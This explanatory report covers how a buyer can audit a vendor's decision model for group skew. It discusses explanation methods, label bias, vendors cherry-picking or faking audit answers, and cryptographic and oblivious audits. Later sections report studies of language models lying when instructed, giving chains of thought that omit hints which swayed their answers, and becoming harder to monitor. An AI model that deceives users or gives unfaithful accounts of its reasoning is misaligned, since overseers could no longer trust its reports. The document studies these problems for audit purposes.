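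An attribution describes which inputs moved one person's score. Skew is a difference in outcomes between groups of people, so measuring it requires the model's outputs for many people, their group membership and, to compare error rates, what they actually did.

### What explanations add to a measured gap

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) are more optimistic about explanations. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, they propose using SHAP to detect discrimination. They treat demographic parity as equivalent to a SHAP value near zero for the protected attribute. To detect gaps in error rates between groups, they take people with the same true outcome and compare the protected attribute's SHAP values across groups.

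Researchers tried this on the COMPAS data. They had no access to the original model, so they trained a copy that took race as an input. Race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random among the defendants. The shuffled version is a good control because it shows how large a value can arise by chance. But the result applies to the copy, which had the same gaps in its data as the other reconstructions of COMPAS.

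The town's two models also show that the proposed equivalence is wrong. The original has zero attribution and a large gap in average scores, while the adjusted model has a large attribution and no gap. Jain and colleagues' method could still flag the original model if the copy left out the address. A copy built only from late forms and group membership would give late claimants 0.70 in group A and 0.40 in group B, because membership would stand in for the address. The result would therefore depend on which inputs the analyst included.

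A stronger case for explanations is that they can help to account for a gap after someone has measured it. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) describes a method by Begley and colleagues, who average each input's Shapley values within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. Because the shares of each person's score add up, the differences add up to the gap. For the town, with a reference case in group B who lives outside the North and has no late forms, the calculation gives:

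| Input | Contribution to the gap, original model | Contribution to the gap, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| North district | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Late forms | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Group membership | 0 | −0.24 |
| Total gap in average score | 0.24 | 0 |

This shows that nearly all of the original gap comes from the address, so asking the vendor to remove the address would narrow the gap far more than asking it to ignore late forms. Late forms contribute a little, even though both groups are late equally often, because a late form counts against people more in the North, where most of group A lives.

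*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a related approach that applies the Shapley formula to the fairness measure itself, to see how much each input changes it. The version described there involves retraining the model on different sets of inputs, which a buyer usually can't do.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) warns that contributions in opposite directions can cancel, as in the right-hand column of the table, so a total of zero doesn't mean that every input affects the groups alike. An explanation reveals these differences, which a comparison of averages misses. Popoola and Sheppard call this kind of problem procedural bias. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group are both approved, but the model penalises debt more in one group and rewards income more in the other.

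They nevertheless conclude that post-hoc methods inherently cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because this would require causal assumptions that the data cannot supply. That seems right when the model relies on proxies for group membership. But when group membership is an explicit input, anyone with query access can change it, keep the other inputs the same and see whether the score changes.

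*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* raises a causal objection to Begley and colleagues' method too. If slow post in the North caused people there to hand in forms late, a decomposition by input would attribute to late forms an effect that began with the address. The paper therefore divides the gap among the causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. This could explain the causes better, but it requires first knowing or assuming what causes what.

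### Signals that nobody suspects

All of this assumes that the town already suspects the address. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faulty models to test whether explanations would also reveal problems a buyer hasn't thought of.

Researchers trained image networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training data they planted a spurious signal, meaning one that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. The signals were a hospital's tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They added the tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to a new image switched the prediction to the class associated with that signal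 more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, attribution maps highlighted it. On the bone X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Attribution maps also highlighted the tag for models that didn't rely on it.

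To imitate someone who doesn't know about the signal, the researchers compared the faulty and sound models' maps on ordinary images. They concluded that attributions didn't reveal the fault, but the evidence is less clear. When the signal was the tag, the two models' maps differed quite a lot for three of the four attribution methods, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. However, a buyer has no sound version of the vendor's model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanation methods in a different way and finds that some may be able to detect unknown signals.

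Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
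|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but only one group clearly rejected the faulty model. That group had received both a warning and explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. TCAV works only if someone thinks of the right concept.

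The study covered only images, and the researchers caution that its findings may not apply to other kinds of data. A fraud model's inputs have names, so a town official would see "North district" in the list instead of having to notice a faint blur. But the official might not know that the district is a proxy for ethnicity. A proxy would also be easy to miss among dozens of inputs, or if it were made up of several inputs together. Comparing outcomes by group doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy, although somebody still has to decide which groups to compare.

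### A model that predicts the wrong thing

A model can be skewed even when the fault isn't in its inputs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. The industry estimates that tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

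The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify automatically, the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

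The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year from age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* suggests several reasons, including barriers to access and a lack of trust in doctors. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also attributes the difference to unequal access, which makes White patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

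A faithful attribution of this score would probably have looked reassuring, because it would have attributed the score to diagnoses, medications and past spending, which are sensible predictors of future spending, and none of it to race. The problem was the label, the quantity the developers had trained the model to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had patients' race, costs and health records as well as the scores.

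The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in what they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse than the total-cost model at identifying expensive patients but better at identifying sick ones. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model's.

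Doctors corrected little of the skew. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer reproduced the finding on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a solution. Including health in what the model predicted reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later revisited the case with a data-based test for unsuitable labels. The test needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify which label would lead to the least bias.

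A bad label can also distort the measurement of skew. Suppose the town's inspectors used to check 60% of claims from the North and 15% of the rest, and caught every fraud they checked. With a true fraud rate of 10% everywhere, they would have recorded fraud in 6% of claims from the North and 1.5% elsewhere. A model trained on these records would learn that the North is four times as risky. By group, the recorded rates would be 5.1% for A and 2.4% for B. This difference comes entirely from checking the North more often, but the vendor could cite it as a difference in base rates that makes some gap unavoidable. Obermeyer and colleagues mention a similar problem in policing, where the data show the crimes that police measure and so reflect how closely they watch each group. The town could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of claims from both districts.

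### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

A skewed model isn't necessarily unlawful, and the law requires particular kinds of evidence. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) examined whether the output of post-hoc tools could establish a prima facie case of discrimination under European Union law, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. According to El-Sharif's (2022) summary of the article, direct and indirect discrimination both require that a protected group was treated less favourably than a comparable group because of some criterion. In direct discrimination the criterion is the protected characteristic itself, while in indirect discrimination it appears neutral but still disadvantages the protected group.

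If either kind of discrimination applies to the original model, it is the indirect kind. The address appears neutral, but the town investigates 80% of group A and 20% of group B, which is evidence of disadvantage. An attribution can help to identify the address as the criterion, but it can't supply the two percentages. This matches El-Sharif's main objection, that post-hoc methods aren't designed to show whether outcomes are equal across groups. EU law allows indirect disadvantage if the criterion is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but the town would struggle to justify using the address because it doesn't predict fraud.

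The adjusted model raises the question of direct discrimination. A person in group B who lives outside the North and hands in forms late scores 0.44 and faces an investigation, while someone in group A with the same facts scores 0.20 and doesn't. An explanation is relevant evidence here because it shows that group membership itself changed the score.

Vale and colleagues also worry that post-hoc tools can be unstable and unfaithful to the model. They therefore conclude that these tools are often useful but should not be the only way to guarantee fair outcomes. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, reached a similar view after examining other areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. Each area requires explanations to have different properties, and current methods don't fully provide those properties,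 especially correctness.

The limits are most serious when a vendor offers an explanation as proof that its model doesn't discriminate. If someone in group A complained and the vendor replied that ethnicity had an attribution of zero, the reply would be accurate and would address direct discrimination, but the complainant could still point to the investigation rates.

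## Checking an explanation that the vendor supplies

A vendor that answers a complaint by reporting an attribution of zero for ethnicity has chosen which explanation to give, and it wants to keep its contract. Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings for explanations. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing. For example, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants to give doctors the most helpful explanation it can. In an adversarial setting, such as when a bank explains why it refused a loan, the provider knows that the recipient may use the explanation against it, so it would prefer one that nobody can contest.

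Bordt and colleagues treat the developer of a system and the organisation that uses it as one party, because their interests usually align, and the person affected as the other. That fits the town and its vendor once a claimant complains. But before the town awards the contract, the vendor wants to make a sale and the town wants to know about any skew in the system, so their interests conflict over disclosing it.

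### Many defensible explanations

According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model's decision has no single true reason that an expert could find. Somebody has to choose an explanation method, its settings and the reference data, and the developer has usually also chosen one model from several that predict about equally well. Each of these choices has reasonable alternatives and can change the explanation.

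A single decision can have many possible explanations. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both made the same prediction for a patient.

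Explanation methods can disagree even when everyone is honest, but a vendor with something to lose has a reason to prefer one result. For the claimant in the North with late forms, the address gets a share of zero if the reference case is a neighbour whose forms were on time. The vendor could defend this choice as comparing like with like. A town that receives only the finished explanation can't tell whether the vendor chose the reference case in advance or tried several first. Vendors can also deliberately make a skewed model's explanations look harmless.

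An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation reflects it at all. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation is then redundant, because the examiner can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing them across groups on data it chooses. Access to the source code and training data would help the examiner rule out tampering. But it wouldn't show that the vendor's settings were wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare the vendor's explanation with.

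"Redundant" is a little too strong, since attributions can help locate the source of a gap that someone has already measured. But the town would want to run that analysis itself.

### Selective counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations leave a provider similar room. Take the vendor's adjusted model, which has group membership as an input. A claimant in group B who lives outside the North and handed in forms late scores 0.44, so the town would investigate. Either of two single changes would have prevented this:

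- If the forms had been on time, the score would have been 0.24.
- If the claimant had belonged to group A, the score would have been 0.20.

Both statements are true. If the vendor always reports the first, no claimant in this position learns that group membership matters.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the provider states a rule for ranking explanations, such as preferring the one that changes the fewest inputs. The paper defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the provider's real rule. In the town's example, the two counterfactuals tie at one change each, so the vendor could report the harmless one without breaking the fewest-changes rule. Hinns and colleagues accept that a tie doesn't prove cherry-picking, but they regard frequent ties as a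 sign that the rule is too loose.

They then studied how much an auditor could detect with different amounts of information. An auditor can detect the most when given the code, the model, the random seeds and the stated ranking rule. In one example, a provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original case. The auditor reran the procedure for ten people and found better explanations that the provider had passed over. When the provider instead claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong for the same ten people and had to check 100 people to find eight discrepancies.

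Ordinary randomness hides the selection from an auditor who has less information. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs that differed in whether the search could change sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the search that could not change them produced explanations that needed fewer changes on average, although the restriction might be expected to make explanations worse. An auditor who looks for suspiciously poor explanations could therefore miss the selection. An auditor who has only the explanations can do very little, except in unusual cases, such as when the explanations imply a pattern too complicated for the type of model the provider claims to use.

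Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure can produce the reported explanation. The provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the method, settings and seeds in advance, preferably through industry-specific standards. The town could likewise specify the rules for ranking and for breaking ties before the vendor runs anything.

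With query access, the town could also find the second counterfactual itself by changing the claimant's group. This works only if the vendor's system answers the town's test queries as it would answer real ones.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues studied three audit tasks, including detecting dishonest answers. For each task, they trained a neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was (a proxy for computing power), and ran every combination 64 times.

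| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

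For the fairness gap, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of deeper access makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor already has. The benefit of computing power may partly reflect the experiment's design, since the probe had to learn to estimate the gap from examples. A town that subtracts one group's average from the other's needs hardly any computing power.

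Goyal and colleagues measured success on the other two tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives each answer a score for how suspicious it looks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if a probe gives two dishonest answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.2, the dishonest answer scores higher in three of the four possible dishonest-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1.

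In the second task, the developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input. When the probe received only yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. To detect a wrong "yes", it would already need information about how the model treats that input. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The average still reached only about 0.69, so many substitutions were hard to detect even with access to the hidden layers. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

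A small buyer can therefore rely on the favorable result from the first task only if the answers are genuine. A town that gets only "investigate" or "don't investigate" can accurately measure the gap between groups in the answers it receives, but the vendor may have prepared those answers for it. Access to the system's internals makes such deception harder, because the vendor would have to fake many intermediate values consistently as well as the final answer.

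The third task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models. Each model had to judge whether statements were true, sometimes with an instruction to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive the user and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer that the probe could see, the one nearest the output. That layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts reached 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98. From the text of the reply alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, the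 only model for which deeper layers kept improving the result.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training, such as a model denying that it knows an answer when a user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie it was close to chance for Llama and Mistral. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, probably because they learned details specific to the training lies. A buyer should therefore be wary of a lie detector tested only on the kind of lie its developer used to build it.

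### Proof that the explanation came from the model

One remedy is to make the vendor use two cryptographic tools to prove that it calculated an explanation correctly. A commitment locks in data without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combined these tools with LIME. Their system works as follows:

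1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model's weights before anyone asks a question. The settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The customer sends a case and a random number. The system adds this number to one that the vendor committed to earlier, and the sum determines which variants of the case LIME creates. Neither side can pick convenient variants.
3. The vendor returns the model's output, the explanation and a proof that it used the committed weights and settings.
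4. The customer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof shows that the vendor's LIME solution is close enough to the best fit. Checking this is easier than repeating LIME's search for the best fit inside the proof, which would be slow. For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, on datasets with 14 to 23 inputs, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Converting the weights to a form that the proof system accepts reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

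With such a proof, the town would know that 0.30 for late forms and 0.40 for the North are LIME's coefficients for the vendor's model. But it wouldn't know whether the model is skewed, and the linear surrogate would still be wrong about late claimants outside the North. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't help if the vendor corrupted the model before committing to it. Preventing that would require a proof of how the vendor trained the model.

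Proofs of training are harder than proofs of a single answer because training runs for a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The computation required is falling, though. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training a language model without proving every step. In a benchmark with synthetic inputs, it reports taking 41 to 59 seconds to produce a certificate and less than half a second to check it.

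For a buyer worried about skew, a proof of the gap would be more useful than a proof of an explanation. *ZK-SR117* (2026) demonstrates one on 32,768 rows of real US mortgage data. The system split the data into 32 batches and proved each in under four seconds, and the gap it certified was within 0.0029 of the true value. An outlier distorted both the proofs and the fairness measure until the researchers fixed and published a rule for preparing the data. A proof guarantees only the calculation, so the buyer still has to check whether the data are suitable.

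The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for small models that work on tables, which would cover something like the town's fraud score. For language models, *zkComposer* (2026) found that an existing system needed 147.7 seconds to prove an answer of 64 tokens (word fragments). The model produced the answer in about 0.09 seconds on the same machine, so the proof took roughly 1,500 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs as a product, and that proofs for the largest models still need research.

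### Audits that hide the test questions

A provider that knows which questions an auditor will ask can prepare for them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This allowed Meta to avoid a crackdown without paying to check ads systematically.

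A vendor can change the result of an ordinary audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose the town tests 200 people from each group. Changing one person's result moves the measured gap by half a percentage point, so a vendor that is one point over the limit needs to change only two answers.

Godinot and colleagues make it harder for the provider to treat test cases differently by hiding them in a larger set. The auditor and the provider agree on the set, and the provider runs its model on every case and commits to the answers. The auditor then picks a random sample and looks up those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from seeing which entries the auditor reads. The provider doesn't have to change its model, and the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Each lookup took between about a millisecond and 3.6 seconds,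 depending on the amount of data.

The auditor also needs canaries, which are cases where it already knows the model's real answer. If the provider returns a different answer for a canary, the auditor has caught it. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a provider that hides half of its gap. On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, the provider would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in the concealed one. The proportion of false answers doubles, which raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries and from 11% to 21% with five.

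The method is much weaker when one group is small. In a dataset of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, even 50 canaries gave less than a 3% chance of detection. The provider also knows the whole set, so it can falsify answers throughout it. A model that passes may treat people differently if they don't resemble anyone in the set.

### Outputs that the vendor doesn't control

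The auditor has to get the canaries from somewhere other than the audit interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor whose only source of yes/no answers is controlled by the provider cannot detect false answers that satisfy the fairness test, no matter how many queries the auditor makes. This is consistent with the chance-level result that Goyal and colleagues found for yes/no answers.

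Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit answers with what ordinary users of the system receive. The two can differ even if the provider is honest. For example, an audit interface might include a field for gender while the public version of a hiring tool accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. The auditor estimates how many mismatches to expect and becomes suspicious only if there are clearly more.

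A test of this approach used income data and a simulated dishonest provider. Guessing gender from names was right 94.2% of the time. When the provider falsified just enough answers to pass the fairness test, using 127 of the 750 available queries as cross-checks gave a 70% chance of catching the provider. The auditor could use those queries to measure the fairness gap instead, so running more cross-checks improves detection but makes the estimate of the gap less precise.

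The second source has to be independent. If the provider says how many mismatches are normal, it can choose a number high enough to cover its false answers. The provider must also be unable to tell the auditor from ordinary users. Even then, a mismatch shows only that the two sources disagree, and the auditor still has to measure the skew separately.

Before the award, the town has no real decisions of its own to compare, but another town that already uses the product might share some. If the vendor's test system returned 0.30 for a late claimant in the North and the other town's records showed 0.80, the buyer would have good reason to ask why. The difference could be innocent, because the two towns might have different versions of the model. After adoption, the town could use its own records as the second source if its contract lets it keep sending test cases.

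## Explaining language models bought as a service

Another vendor might offer the town a general language model instead of a purpose-built fraud score. The town would send each claim over the internet as text, with an instruction such as "Recommend whether to investigate this claim and explain why", and the model would reply in text.

The fraud score has only four possible inputs, so the town could test them all. A claimant's letter can contain anything, and any phrase in it might affect the recommendation. The town also writes the model's instruction, so a fairness test that the vendor ran with a different one may not apply. Staff may start using the model for tasks that nobody evaluated, such as summarising complaints.

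### Models that change after the test

The model behind the service can change too. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) distinguishes moving names, such as "gpt-4o", from fixed snapshots, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". A provider can point a moving name to a new version, so the weights, the provider's instructions to the model and the safety filters can all change without notice. Customers can avoid much of this by requesting a snapshot and recording which one they used.

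Even a snapshot may not stay exactly the same. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may change the software and hardware that run a model, or modify the model itself to block new ways around its safeguards. Regulators who assess a model only once tend to assume the provider will keep serving the same one, and outsiders rarely check whether it does.

An ordinary customer can send the same prompts at intervals to check whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model's parameters are unchanged. A good test rarely raises false alarms, rarely misses real changes and costs little to run. The task is easier if the service returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible pieces of its reply. *Log Probability Tracking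 of LLM APIs* reports that these can reveal even a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request.

If the probability of "investigate" for a test claim moved from 0.40 to 0.43, the town would have reason to suspect a change, but it would still have to repeat its comparison between groups to find out whether the skew had changed. A contract clause like the GSA's, which requires contractors to report changes that materially increase bias, helps only if the contractor has measured the bias.

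### Attribution to words in the prompt

LIME and KernelSHAP can treat the words of a prompt as inputs and keep or remove them. Suppose a claimant's letter mentions missing the deadline and living in the North district. The town could create four versions of the letter: one with both phrases, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. If the language model's probabilities of recommending an investigation matched the fraud model's scores, the Shapley values would again be 0.30 for the missed deadline and 0.40 for the district.

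This requires only query access, which every customer has, but it works best when the service returns probabilities. If the service returns only text, the town has to send each version many times and count the recommendations. If the true probability is 0.40, sending a version 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100), or about 0.05. A rough explanation of one claim, using four versions, would take 400 queries. If the service always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt doesn't help, and the town can attribute only the decision, not its probability.

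Integrated gradients requires the model's weights. A customer has these when running an open-weight model, whose developer has published them, but not when using a closed service.

Deleting a phrase also doesn't necessarily delete the information, because the letter might still name a street or a school in the North. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models treated otherwise anonymous job candidates differently depending on which college's alumni network they belonged to. The study used two historically Black colleges and two predominantly White ones. An attribution to the candidate's name would have missed this, since the models weren't given names.

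Small changes in wording can themselves affect a model's answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model's answers less accurate. If the recommendation changes after the town deletes a phrase, the cause may be the odd sentence left behind rather than the missing information. Replacing "North" with "South" is probably a fairer test, since it leaves a normal sentence.

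### Reasons the model gives for itself

A customer can get an explanation from a language model by asking for one. Reasoning models also write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer, but some services don't show it to customers.

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may sound convincing without describing how it reached that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that an accurate description is unlikely, because the model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer and has no separate information about how it produced the answer.

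*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that researchers can test. They add a detail to the prompt and see whether the answer changes. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if and only if it changed the answer. An explanation can therefore fail by omitting a detail that changed the answer or by citing one that didn't. Most experiments have looked for omissions.

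*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes 2023 work in which Turpin and colleagues put misleading features in prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically influenced the models' answers to a set of difficult questions, but the chains of thought didn't mention the features.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

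Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 exam and science questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. For each of these cases, Young used another language model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

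| Hint | Influenced cases whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to the top of the list and influenced too few answers for a useful comparison. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation (R² = 0.07), so a buyer can't assume that a larger model gives more faithful reasons.

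These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgment is measured. When Young used keyword searches, with three language models to judge unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment contributed to the difference. The provider may also have updated the model between the two studies, and such silent changes can undermine research as well as purchasing. Both studies still found many omissions.

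### When the customer sees only the answer

Omissions are more common in the final answer than in the chain of thought. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the answer the hint suggested:

| Where the keywords appeared | Cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
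| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, a keyword appeared in 93% of the chains of thought but in none of the 819 final answers. A customer who saw only the answers would have had no sign that the hint had influenced them. Keywords were confined to the chain of thought much less often for Qwen3.5-27B, in 19.6% of cases.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which are more likely to turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. Even so, a buyer who wants to rely on the model's stated reasons has good grounds to ask the vendor for the full chain of thought.

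Reasoning can also be unfaithful without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in how models justified yes/no answers to ordinary test questions. Models that write out extended reasoning were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

The chain of thought may also become less useful as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

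Customers can check one kind of stated reason themselves by asking the model which change to the text would have reversed its decision, then making that change and sending the text again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing changes that reversed their decisions. This doesn't contradict Young's finding about size, because proposing a change that works is a different task from mentioning everything that influenced an answer. Prompting models to base their changes on stated rationales made the changes more like those people would choose, but less likely to work.

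### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested whether language models' stated reasons would reveal discrimination in a realistic task. They asked the models to decide which job candidates to interview. They used the résumés of real people in information technology, changing the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or White, or a man or a woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions to avoid bias.

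In a simple version of the task, these instructions made the interview rates almost equal. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

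Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the measurable gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For this condition, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps persisted after the researchers removed one possible cause, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page.

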